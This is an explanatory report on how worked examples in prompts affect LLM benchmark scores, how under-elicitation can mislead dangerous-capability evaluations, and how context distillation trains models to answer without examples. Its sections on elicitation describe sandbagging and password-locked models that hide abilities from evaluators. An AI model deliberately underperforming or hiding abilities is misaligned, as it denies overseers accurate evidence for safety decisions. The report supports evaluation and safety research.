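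*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, October 2026) used far more examples, with 100, 200 or 300 in the prompt. It tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 200 questions from each of six datasets. The prompts asked for short answers without explanations. The last three columns give the few-shot gap in points.

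| Dataset | Zero-shot accuracy | 100 examples | 200 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary Math QA | 54.5% | +8.0 | +6.0 | +4.0 |
| Logical Fallacy Detection | 78.0% | +3.5 | +7.0 | +2.0 |
| Navigate (following directions) | 66.5% | +3.0 | +3.0 | +5.0 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 90.0% | −1.5 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| Social IQA (social situations) | 77.5% | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
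| Fact Checker | 80.5% | +1.0 | +6.0 | +5.0 |
| Average | 74.5% | +2.4 | +3.3 | +2.4 |

The gap did not reliably grow with more examples. The average gap peaked at 200 examples, and the gain on arithmetic shrank as the prompt grew. Examples did not help on BoolQ, possibly because each question comes with the passage needed to answer it.

Choosing examples well seems to have mattered more than having hundreds of them. Average accuracy was 78.3% when a search system selected the five examples most similar to each question from a pool of 300, compared with 76.9% when every prompt contained all 300. On arithmetic, the five retrieved examples raised accuracy by 11.5 points over zero-shot.

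These differences are somewhat uncertain. The average gain at 200 examples is 40 more correct answers out of 1,200. Krazius and colleagues tested only whether the best set-up on each dataset beat the second best, and found no significant differences. For most datasets, that test did not compare few-shot with zero-shot prompting. The 200-example result is also the best of three, so the gap looks slightly larger than if they had fixed the number of examples in advance.

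### When the examples are part of the question

In some specialist tests, removing the examples would change what the model has to do. *CME-SpectrumBench* (Wong, Tennyson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can analyse simulated data from experiments on the electrons inside materials. Each dataset is a large grid of signal strengths at different energies and, often, momenta. Nearly all of the 190 questions include three example datasets with their answers, then a fourth for the model to analyse.

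In one question, the model gets the Fermi energy (roughly, the highest energy that electrons occupy in a cold material) for datasets A, B and C, and has to find the value for D. It must work out a method from the examples, because the prompt doesn't prescribe one. A zero-shot version would need to replace the examples with a fuller explanation, and the score would depend on how well someone wrote that explanation. Wong and colleagues chose few-shot prompts partly to make the scores depend less on the evaluator's skill.

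In preliminary tests, models sometimes repeated an answer from the examples instead of analysing the new data. GPT-J had done something similar with labels in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. Wong and colleagues made sure that the correct answers never matched those in the examples, so copying could not earn credit by accident. Their scoring formula for a single number is

score = γ² / ((x − x₀)² + γ²)

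where x is the model's answer, x₀ the correct one, and γ the error allowed for half marks. For energies, γ is 0.003 electronvolts. An answer that misses by this amount scores 0.5, while a copied answer that misses by a whole electronvolt scores about 0.00001.

The task was still hard with examples. Among models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best average score was 0.34 out of 1 when they had to read the numbers directly. When they could write and run code, the best score rose to 0.46, about the same as the 0.45 from a program that a graduate student wrote in three days.

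Wong and colleagues did not run the questions without examples, so the size of the few-shot gap is unknown. They could not easily vary the number of examples either, because the examples take up around 100,000 tokens, and longer inputs usually lowered the scores in tests at different data resolutions. Removing an example could therefore help the model by shortening the prompt, while also removing useful information.

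### Tests that forbid visible reasoning

Few-shot examples also help evaluators measure how much a model can work out before it writes anything. The model has to answer without writing out its reasoning, and examples with immediate answers show it that format.

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025), Greenblatt tested many models on 907 mostly easy competition mathematics problems. Each prompt contained ten solved problems and an instruction to give only a number. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45.2% right. Stating the problem five times raised this to 51.2%, and adding a count from 1 to 300 before the answer had almost the same effect. With reasoning allowed, the model solved 90.6%. All the tests without reasoning used ten examples, so they do not show how much those examples contributed.

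A January 2026 follow-up, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026), provides part of the missing comparison. Models had to add two numerical facts, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Without examples, Opus 4.5 got 64.7% right when the question appeared once and 84.7% when it appeared five times. With ten examples and the question appearing five times, it got 85.7%.

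When the question was repeated, the few-shot gap was only 1.0 point. Greenblatt concludes that repetition can substitute for examples here but does not know why. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, did better on the repeated questions without examples than with them. The 64.7% score was far below what Opus 4.5 could do, but closing most of that shortfall required no solved problems.

The test required models to answer without reasoning first, but users could not turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. Greenblatt therefore always included 20 examples, which made the model much less likely to reason before answering. Without examples, it would have broken the rule more often, so a zero-shot score would have been hard to compare fairly.

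Later in 2026, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and others extended this work in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks and estimated that GPT-5.5, without visible reasoning, has a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that take people about three minutes. Their summary describes prompts tailored to each benchmark and restrictions on output format, but it does not mention worked examples or compare zero-shot with few-shot scores. They warn that forced short answers may be unfamiliar to reasoning models and that better elicitation could raise the results.

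### How much carries over to the strongest models?

Evidence from small open models does not show how large the gap is in the strongest models of 2026. The most thorough comparison covers only two mathematics benchmarks and models with at most 72 billion parameters. The test results described above for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 do not include the gap.

The size of the gap is also hard to predict from the trend towards better models. Better models need less help to recognise an ordinary task, which should shrink the gap. But in Pan and colleagues' experiments, larger models were also better at learning an unfamiliar code from examples. The gap could therefore grow on tasks where the examples contain information missing from the instruction.

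| Few-shot gap | Models and task | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Qwen3-8B on two subjective classification datasets | +10 to +17 points |
| Positive | Some older or weaker open models on school mathematics | Significant after corrected scoring |
| Small on average | GPT-4o-mini on six tasks with short answers | +2.4 to +3.3 points, varying by task |
| Near zero | Most recent open models on school mathematics, with reasoning | Within about 0.2 points at best on GSM8K, often slightly negative on MATH |
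| Near zero | Claude Opus 4.5 adding two facts without visible reasoning, with the question repeated | +1.0 point |
| Negative | DeepSeek-R1-0528 reasoning about absurd worlds | −2 to −12 points |
| Negative | Models in a Southeast Asian benchmark on mathematics and science, with answer-only examples | Notably worse |
| Unknown | 2026 frontier models on specialist physics data | No zero-shot comparison |

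## Why can a zero-shot score mislead a capability evaluation?

A zero-shot score can mislead when a developer uses it to argue that a model cannot do something dangerous. Users can write better prompts, add worked examples or train the model further, and any of these might bring out an ability the test missed. In the documented cases of underestimation, however, most of the lost performance came from poor tools, too few attempts and too little training, rather than from missing examples.

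### From a failed test to a claim of inability

A model that writes a working program for breaking into a server has proved that it can, but one that fails doesn't necessarily lack the skill. It may have misread the request, refused, or put its answer in the wrong place. Developers of advanced models often rely on such failures to defend a release, arguing that the model did too badly on tests of hacking or weapons knowledge to be dangerous. *Declare and Justify* (2024) lists adequate elicitation among the assumptions behind such arguments. If that assumption is wrong, evaluators can get a false negative, missing an ability that the model has.

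*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make the model exhibit it. Asking a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable in this sense. Giving it a French–English dictionary is not, because the prompt then supplies the ability.

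Write P for the set of reasonable prompts and A(p) for the model's accuracy with prompt p. The best accuracy that prompting can reach is

A* = max A(p), over all p in P

The zero-shot prompt belongs to P, so A_0 can be at most A*. A low A_0 therefore sets no upper limit on A*. Adding examples gives the evaluator a second lower bound, A_k, which may be higher or lower than A_0 because examples sometimes hurt performance. The larger of the two is the better estimate of A*, but it is still only a lower bound because nobody can try every prompt.

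Small details of a prompt can affect a model's answers even when nobody intends them to. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

### What users can add

Hidden ability matters for safety only if someone or something can bring it out. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives three reasons to test models with some enhancement. People may fine-tune the model, for instance after the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. Even if the weights stay secure, many users will try different prompts. And an outside evaluator may worry that the developer has tuned the model to fail the particular tasks in the test.

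Putting worked examples in a prompt is one of the easiest ways to improve a model's performance. It requires no access to the weights and no special software, but it does require correct solutions. A novice trying to make a weapon might struggle to get these, so a test with examples written by expert virologists may overstate what the novice could achieve. Getting them is easier if solutions to similar problems are already public, or if the model can write useful examples itself, as text-davinci-003 did on a set of reasoning tasks.

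How much elicitation is enough depends on which risk the evaluator is trying to bound. If the concern is what people could deliberately make a model do, the test is adequate when the evaluator has at least as much skill, time and access as the likely attackers. Few-shot prompting is one method an attacker could use, and it may be one of the more important ones for an attacker who can only send prompts. Testing with few-shot prompts does not cover an attacker who can fine-tune the model.

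A model might also behave differently in deployment than in testing, even when nobody is trying to misuse it. An AI agent that has worked on a large program for several hours has a prompt full of code, error messages and its own earlier actions. Some of that material may happen to work like solved examples, and it could bring out behaviour that short test prompts did not.

Few-shot tests give an evaluator some idea of how strongly a model responds to such material. But they cover very few of the contexts a deployed model will meet. Eight worked arithmetic problems, for example, have little in common with a long work log. Few-shot tests are also a poor defence against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, because the model can ignore the examples. Fine-tuning is more likely to overcome sandbagging, provided that the model also underperforms on the training problems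 and that the training rewards better answers.

Zero-shot testing is more realistic than few-shot testing if the aim is to predict how well a model will serve a typical user, because ordinary users seldom include solved problems in their prompts. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers has little reason to care what the model could do with eight carefully chosen examples.

A claim that a model cannot help with an attack, though, must also hold for unusual users. The UK's AI Security Institute therefore wants evaluations to test models at "the upper limit of their abilities" (*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*). A bare prompt may not even match ordinary use, since many products give the model instructions, documents and tools along with the user's question.

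### When examples make the score too high

Few-shot scores can also be too high, in which case A_k is no longer a lower bound. This can happen when the examples include a reference solution or a near-copy of one.

Examples can also reveal a quirk of the test. If the longest option is usually correct in a multiple-choice test on laboratory methods, for example, ten solved questions might be enough for the model to pick up the pattern. This would raise its score without requiring any knowledge of laboratory work, and it would not make the model more useful in a laboratory.

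If worked examples raise a model's score only by getting it to put its answer where the scoring script can find it, the higher score is the more accurate one. In its guidelines, METR distinguishes spurious failures, which are easy to fix and are weak evidence about ability, from real failures, which have no obvious fix. Failure to follow a simple format is spurious, and METR tells evaluators to fix the problem and rerun the task, or to count the run as a success.

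The same guidelines treat missing information, such as today's date or how a tool works, as spurious if one piece of text added to every prompt would supply it. A hint that helps with only one task does not qualify. By this standard, evaluators can easily defend a fixed set of worked examples used for a whole test, but would have a harder time defending examples they wrote for each question after seeing how the model failed.

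METR also recommends that evaluators develop their methods on one set of tasks and measure the score on another. If the model does much better on the development tasks, the methods may be overfitted to those tasks. METR calls these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and acknowledges in its overview of testing resources that they can produce errors in both directions. Evaluators will overestimate the model if they dismiss real failures as spurious, and underestimate it if they miss an easy fix.

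### When the gap changes a decision

Suppose a developer has decided to add strong safeguards if a model scores at least T on a test. Zero-shot testing gives the wrong answer, compared with few-shot testing, when A_0 is below T and A_k is not. Since A_k = A_0 + G, this happens when

T − G ≤ A_0 < T

If the threshold is 50% and the gap is 1 point, like the one for Claude Opus 4.5 on repeated questions, only zero-shot scores from 49% up to 50% would mislead. With a gap of 16.6 points, like the one for Qwen3-8B on SemEval-2018, the range starts at 33.4%. Qwen3-8B scored 44.0 zero-shot, which is within that range, so the zero-shot and few-shot tests would have led to opposite decisions. Asking the model for a chain of thought, still without examples, would also have raised its score past the threshold, to 66.1.

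Random error can also swamp a small gap. On a test with 100 independent questions and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 percentage points. A gap of 1 point is too small to matter much in such a test, and the developer would learn more from additional questions.

Small gaps may matter more in long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and the model must get every one right, a 90% success rate per step gives it a 12% chance of finishing. At 95% per step, the chance is 36%, so a 5-point improvement on each step becomes a 24-point improvement on the whole task. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model cannot recover from them. The results would differ for agents that notice and correct their mistakes, so the calculation only illustrates why short question sets can be a poor guide to how much a gap matters in longer work.

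A developer can allow for missed ability by adding a safety margin m and ruling out danger only if A + m < T. Choosing m is difficult because the developer has to estimate the effect of elicitation that nobody has done.

Some developers now rely less on a single cut-off. The safety policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. Under such a policy, an underestimate of a model's capability is less likely to determine the outcome by itself, but it still distorts the evidence used in the assessment.

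### Recovering an ability that researchers had hidden

Evaluators rarely know a model's best attainable score, so they cannot tell how much their elicitation missed. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities in open models. Because they knew how well each model could do, they could measure how much of that performance various kinds of training recovered when the training did not use their knowledge of how to bring the ability back.

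In the main tests, models with about 7 billion weights had to write code, solve competition mathematics problems, explain errors in code, and answer questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| What the training used | How much of the hidden ability came back |
|---|---|
| One good solution | Often most of it, on tasks with long answers |
| A few hundred correct answers | Most of it on MMLU |
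| Solutions from a weaker model | More than the weaker model's own accuracy, but often far from all of it |
| The model's own attempts, marked right or wrong | Most of it on code and error explanations, if the first attempts were good enough |

On the tasks with long answers, training on 512 solutions worked little better than training on four. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU needed more examples because a multiple-choice answer contains much less information than a full solution. Explaining errors in code was a partial exception, since one reference explanation was enough for much of the improvement, but even many left the model well short of its known best.

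Performance also recovered on problems outside the training set. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on 512 solutions from a single area, such as one group of mathematics topics, usually recovered performance about as well as training on solutions from every area. The results were less consistent for MMLU subjects.

These results came from fine-tuning, so "one good solution" means a single solution that the model was trained on many times, not a one-shot prompt. The paper's evidence on prompting comes from MMLU, where the model did badly even though each prompt contained a worked example with the correct answer. Fine-tuning then recovered most of its ability. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that few-shot prompting is "sometimes not enough".

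The test shows that a model can have an ability that a prompt with a correct worked example doesn't reveal. But the example failed partly because the researchers had hidden the ability in a way that was meant to withstand it, so the test can't show how often this happens in models that nobody has tampered with.

To test Claude 3 for dangerous abilities in 2024, Anthropic fine-tuned it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, training on a weaker model's work often left much of the ability hidden, and they say this weakens the conclusions one can draw from Anthropic's test. Poor worked examples in a prompt could also make a model perform below its ability if it copies their quality as well as their format.

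A model can learn from its own attempts only if some of them succeed. In one method, the model made 640 attempts in each of 50 rounds and was trained on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the coding ability but worked less well on mathematics, where the first attempts gave the training few correct solutions to use.

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that deliberately hidden abilities may be unusually easy to recover. In a small artificial task, models that had hidden the ability from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to recover it as models that had first learned the task and then learned to hide it. When an ability is missing from a model's answers for ordinary reasons, good answers may differ more from what the model would naturally produce. So an evaluator who trains a model on one solution and sees no improvement has not shown that the ability is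 absent.

### How much elicitation added to GPT-4

In 2024, METR measured how elicitation affected the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 tasks in programming, computer administration, research and similar work. It compared the raw model with versions that had gone through OpenAI's post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It then tried to improve the best version with its own software.

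| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw GPT-4, basic software, with a few-shot demonstration | 5% (± 2) |
| GPT-4 as released in June 2023, basic software | 30% (± 6) |
| The same release with METR's better tools, prompts and choice of actions | 38% (± 6) |

The raw model's 5% success rate is a few-shot score, because METR had added a demonstration of how an agent behaves to the prompt. Post-training raised the success rate by about 25 percentage points, roughly as much as METR's best agent gained when METR switched it from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

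This supports the objection that few-shot prompting is weak elicitation, but less strongly than it would appear from the scores alone. METR spent only a day or two on the raw model's prompt and thought more work would probably have raised the model's score. METR also chose some groups of tasks because a GPT-4 Turbo agent had succeeded on at least one of them, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents.

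METR's own improvements added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. Its best agent had tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. At every step it generated eight possible actions, and a second model trained on 8,947 human ratings chose among them. METR took the result as tentative evidence that large further gains are hard to get once a developer has trained a model well to act as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

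Changing the agent software lowered a model's performance more easily than it raised it. Versions of two public agent programs, AutoGPT and a LangChain implementation of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic software with the same model.

The figures also show how a safety margin can fail. Suppose the danger threshold was 25% and the margin was 10 points. A developer who tested only the raw model, which scored 5%, would have added the margin to get 15% and ruled out danger, but post-training raised the score to 30%. METR therefore recommends training a model to follow instructions and use tools before evaluating it, and using the margin for possible later improvements.

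These findings all concern models from 2023. Current models can do far longer tasks, and they could gain much more or less from prompts, tools and training.

### Where company evaluations fell short

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) lists several cases where published results seemed to understate what a model could do.

- **Anthropic** reported 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. METR had previously got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same part. Anthropic said that the scores were not directly comparable.
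- **Meta** tested a model on hacking tasks, and other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation. On one set, the score rose from 5% to 100%.
- **Google DeepMind** reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. It later recalculated the score to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72.

These gaps are far larger than most of the few-shot gaps measured in recent models, and they came mostly from tools and settings. Stein-Perlman complains in general that companies leave out important tools, allow only one attempt, and let models give up early or format their answers incorrectly. Stein-Perlman does not mention missing worked examples, although they might have helped with the formatting.

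Stein-Perlman says the cases are not a fair sample, because companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. A large error also does not always hide a danger. Stein-Perlman thinks Meta was right that its model lacked dangerous hacking abilities, but that the company reached this conclusion from a bad test.

The number of attempts deserves particular attention because it can change a score so much without changing the model or the prompt. If a model succeeds on 10% of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in ten is

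1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

Counting a task as passed after one success in ten attempts is a fair measure of the threat if an attacker can easily recognise a success, as when a program either breaks into a server or doesn't. It is less useful if the attacker cannot tell which of the ten answers is right. Anthropic once planned to use this rule because someone could probably improve such a model's success rate without much difficulty.

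By November 2025, the leading developers were reporting more about their methods. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight companies and found descriptions of elicitation for three.

| Company and model | Attempts and computing | Tools and agent software | Prompts | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits, extended reasoning, five attempts on some virology questions | Code editor, terminal and other agent tools | Revised after studying failures | Versions trained to be helpful without refusing |
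| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Twelve attempts on hacking challenges, repeated runs on AI research tasks | Tools in hacking tests | Used, but the tests are not specified | Versions trained not to refuse, among others |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts on hacking tests | Tools, and software that prompts the model to reflect | Open-ended prompts and longer conversations | None listed |

The table has only "Not Mentioned" for the other five companies (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud). It doesn't list few-shot prompting for any company. This is weak evidence about what the companies did, because "prompt engineering" can include worked examples and a company may run tests that it doesn't describe.

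If a model declines to answer a question about a pathogen, its score reflects the refusal. Adding examples to the prompt may not fix this, but testing a version that doesn't refuse can. For the same reason, it matters which version of a model the evaluators tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable's additional safeguards prevent it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so a low score from Fable on those tasks would not be evidence that the underlying model lacks the ability.

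### What the EU's code requires

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation among the commitments that developers' policies tend to share. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is more detailed. It asks developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to use elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimises the risk of underestimating a model. It also asks them to minimise the risk that the model deceives its evaluators, for example by sandbagging.

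The code gives changes to computing time, rate limits, tools and agent software, along with fine-tuning and prompt engineering, as examples of suitable methods. It does not mention worked examples or require a few-shot score. At a minimum, it requires developers to match both the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study and the way the developers expect people to use it.

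This standard answers the dispute about ordinary use by requiring both kinds of test. If likely attackers could collect solved problems and put them in a prompt, a developer who tested only bare prompts would not meet the standard, unless a stronger method already accounted for any improvement the examples could bring. A test with fine-tuning and good tools might do so, but the developer would still need a reason to believe it did, since fine-tuning on poor solutions can leave an ability hidden.

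The European Commission's code also requires the safety margin to account for possible remaining under-elicitation, though it gives no formula. Evaluation teams must have enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower the scores. They should also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for the work for most of the risks in question.

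Developers must then explain to the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model's capabilities, how they scored the tests, and how results differed between model versions and test settings. They must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Those samples could show whether a prompt contained worked examples, and whether an answer marked wrong was actually wrong or just in a format the scoring script couldn't parse.

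The code is voluntary. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but they may also show this by other means, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce the underlying rules, including by demanding information or access to a model.

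Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. The Future of Life Institute found no description of elicitation for five companies. Of these, only xAI appears on the European Commission's page, and it signed only the safety chapter.

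## How does a model learn to answer as if it had seen the examples?

A model can learn to answer without worked examples by training on answers it wrote when the examples were in its prompt. Each training text pairs the problem with one of these answers and leaves out the examples. On a database task, this method closed about 80% of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot performance with four examples and 99% with eight. Two better-known experiments are weaker evidence about the gap because the researchers did not report zero-shot accuracy after training.

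Researchers call self-distillation off-policy when the student trains on text the teacher generated. A student can also train on its own text, which requires a different procedure.

### One problem, step by step

This illustration reuses the cafeteria problem (23 apples, 20 used, 6 bought), with the solved tennis ball problem as the only worked example. The model's answers are invented.

| Step | What happens to the apple problem |
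|---|---|
| 1. Collect problems | The developer adds it to a pool of problems, without its answer. |
| 2. Answer with examples | The model reads the tennis solution and then the apple problem, and writes four answers. Three reach 9 and one reaches 27. |
| 3. Filter (optional) | The developer keeps the three answers that agree. |
| 4. Delete the examples | The developer attaches each remaining answer, such as "23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9.", to the apple problem alone. |
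| 5. Fine-tune | Training makes the same model more likely to give these answers when it sees only the apple problem. |
| 6. Test | The model answers new problems with no examples in its prompt. |

The developer needs correct answers only if the filter uses them, so the method works with almost any set of problems. If real problems are scarce, the model can write more. Snell, Klein and Zhong generated most of their practice problems this way in *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022).

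In step 5, write x for the bare problem and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the saved answer. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

−Σ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where π_θ is the probability that the student gives to each token after reading the problem and the earlier part of the answer. If the student gives the final "9" a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.61 to the loss. At 0.9 it adds only 0.11. The sum covers the answer and leaves out the problem, because the student has to learn to solve problems, not to write them. *Skill-to-LoRA* (2026) uses the same loss to train a small set of extra weights for each of an AI agent's skills, which then replaces the written instructions for that skill.

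Step 4 can go wrong if the shortened prompt no longer shows which task to do. Snell and colleagues numbered four classification tasks. The teacher saw the full instructions, while the student saw only the task's number and the text to classify. After training the student, they swapped the tasks' numbers and trained it again.

When each number appeared in training only with its own task's texts, the student relied only partly on the number. It got 68% right with the correct number and 61% with a wrong one, apparently because it identified the task from the kind of text. When any number could appear with any text in training, accuracy was 70% with the correct number and 16% with a wrong one. So a student may learn a different cue from the one the developer intended, unless the training problems rule it out.

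### Measuring the distance between student and teacher

A sampled answer leaves out much of what the teacher's probabilities contain. If the teacher gives 9 a probability of 0.7 and 27 a probability of 0.2, any single answer shows at most one of them. The student can instead train on the probabilities themselves. The usual measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For probabilities P and Q over the same possible outputs y,

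KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y))

KL is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. Its value depends on the order of P and Q. If P gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and Q gives it 0.7, and both put the rest on the same wrong answer, then KL(P ‖ Q) is 0.116 nats and KL(Q ‖ P) is 0.154 nats.

For self-distillation, write c for the set of worked examples in the teacher's prompt, π for the original model and π_θ for the student. The loss is

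L(θ) = average over x and c of KL(π(·|x, c) ‖ π_θ(·|x))

where the dot stands for all possible answers. With the teacher first, the student pays a high price for giving a low probability to an answer that the teacher often gives. Training on sampled answers aims for the same student. Averaged over many samples, its loss is higher than this one by a fixed amount, which reflects the randomness of the teacher's answers and doesn't depend on the student.

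*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version of this loss as "context distillation". Its c was a fixed prompt of about 4,600 words, containing fourteen conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. A model with 52 billion weights read this prompt followed by ordinary text, half of it from general training data and half from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. At each position, the researchers saved the model's 50 highest token probabilities and grouped the rest together. They then trained models to match these probabilities without the prompt.

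The trained models behaved much like prompted ones on tests of helpfulness, honesty and toxic language. Human raters slightly preferred the prompted models, choosing them about 53% of the time. Askell and colleagues also trained smaller models on the 52-billion-parameter model's probabilities, so only the largest model was trained on its own.

The experiment tested the students without the prompt, but the prompt had shown how to converse rather than how to solve a type of problem, so the experiment did not measure a few-shot gap in problem solving. It also did not filter for correctness, because the training text came from existing documents and the teacher supplied only probabilities.

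### Why the best student is an average

A developer may use different worked examples for different training problems, or several sets for the same problem. The student sees none of them, so it has to give one set of probabilities for each problem, and the best it can do is match the average of the teacher's probabilities across the different examples.

To see why, fix a problem x. Write π_c for the teacher's probabilities with example set c, and π̄ for their average over all the sets. Since log(π_c / π_θ) = log(π_c / π̄) + log(π̄ / π_θ), the loss splits into two parts:

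average over c of KL(π_c ‖ π_θ) = average over c of KL(π_c ‖ π̄) + KL(π̄ ‖ π_θ)

Training can change only KL(π̄ ‖ π_θ), which falls to zero when the student matches the average π̄. The other part is the mutual information between the examples and the answer, which measures how much knowing the examples the teacher saw would help predict its answer.

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves this result, and *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) calls the remainder an "irreducible mutual information gap". Both papers mainly study teachers that see a reference solution, but the same algebra applies when the teacher sees worked examples instead.

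Suppose a developer uses three example sets equally often, and there is only one possible wrong answer.

| Teacher's examples | Probability of the right answer | KL from teacher to best student |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.9 | 0.116 |
| Set B | 0.7 | 0 |
| Set C | 0.5 | 0.087 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.068 |

The student with the lowest loss gives the right answer a probability of 0.7, and its loss is still about 0.068 nats. A student that gave the right answer a probability of 0.9 would be more accurate, but its loss would be higher, at 0.221 nats. Unfiltered imitation therefore makes a student less accurate if it is already better than its average teacher.

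Averaging can also help. If we always pick the student's most likely answer, this student gets the problem right every time, because it gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and the wrong one 0.3. With set C, the teacher finds both answers equally likely. The average works a bit like a vote among example sets, so a few badly chosen sets need not spoil the result.

With a fixed prompt, the student has only one teacher to imitate, so in principle it can match that teacher exactly and bring the loss to zero. But if the developer had fixed set C as the prompt, a student that matched the teacher exactly would still be right only half the time. A low loss shows that the student imitates the teacher well, so the developer still needs to test accuracy separately.

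The remaining loss is largest when the answer depends entirely on the examples, as with Pan and colleagues' arbitrary codes. If 0 means "positive" in half the prompts and "negative" in the other half, and the teacher always decodes it correctly, a loss of log 2 (about 0.69 nats) remains. *PAST* (2026) constructs a similar case in which training on the student's own text with a perfect teacher leaves the student unchanged.

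In longer answers, the student learns to predict each token of the teacher's text from the earlier ones. If some example sets produce one-line solutions and others produce long ones, the opening words often show which kind will follow. A well-trained student would therefore write some short solutions and some long ones, in the same proportions as the teacher, rather than blend the two kinds word by word.

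*One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) computes the average explicitly. It hides random parts of a reference solution from the teacher, averages the teacher's probabilities over these partial views, and trains the student on the result.

### Keeping or dropping the reasoning

The developer also has to decide how much of the teacher's answer the student should reproduce. For the apple problem, the student could learn to write "23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9." It would still reason in writing, but without seeing the examples. The developer could also remove the working and train the student to write only "The answer is 9." This is harder to learn because the student has to do the arithmetic before it writes anything.

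Snell and colleagues trained a model to do addition without writing out its working. They first trained T5-small on 500 sums with written working, and it then got 93% of eight-digit sums right. Next they trained a student model on the final answers alone, and its accuracy without written working rose from 0% to 95%. Two other training methods that also used the written working reached 72% and 61% with the same amount of data.

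A model with 11 billion weights improved only from 1% to 17%. Its training differed in several ways, including a large share of unrelated tasks to stop it from forgetting them. It also kept two worked examples in its prompt, each with a direct answer. Because of these differences, the result doesn't show that larger models are worse at absorbing written working. In both cases, the teacher's skill came from earlier training on written working, so neither result measures the effect of worked examples in a prompt.

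Comparing the student with the teacher gives a clean measure of how much of the few-shot gap training has closed only if the two differ solely in whether they have examples. If the teacher also has written reasoning and the student doesn't, the comparison mixes the effect of the examples with the effect of the reasoning. The same mistake made the 8-point gap on GSM8K look like 38.3 points.

### Why not train on the examples themselves?

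A developer with a few worked examples could skip the teacher and fine-tune the model directly on them. Askell and colleagues illustrate the drawback with counting. A model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list does not predict that a new text will start at 64, although it quickly picks up the pattern once a count is under way. Fine-tuning on a text makes the model more likely to write similar text, whereas distillation trains it to continue as if it had just read that text.

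Snell and colleagues compared the two approaches on SPIDER, a benchmark in which the model turns English questions about a database into SQL queries. The teacher was Incoder, a coding model with 6.7 billion weights. It saw a description of the database, four or eight solved questions about it, and a new question. The student saw only the description and the new question.

| Condition | 4 examples | 8 examples |
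|---|---|---|
| Teacher, with examples | 27.7% | 28.2% |
| Student before training | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Student after self-distillation | 22.1% | 27.9% |
| Model fine-tuned directly on the examples | 13.4% | 18.9% |

The gap recovered with four examples is

(22.1 − 0.3) / (27.7 − 0.3) = 80%

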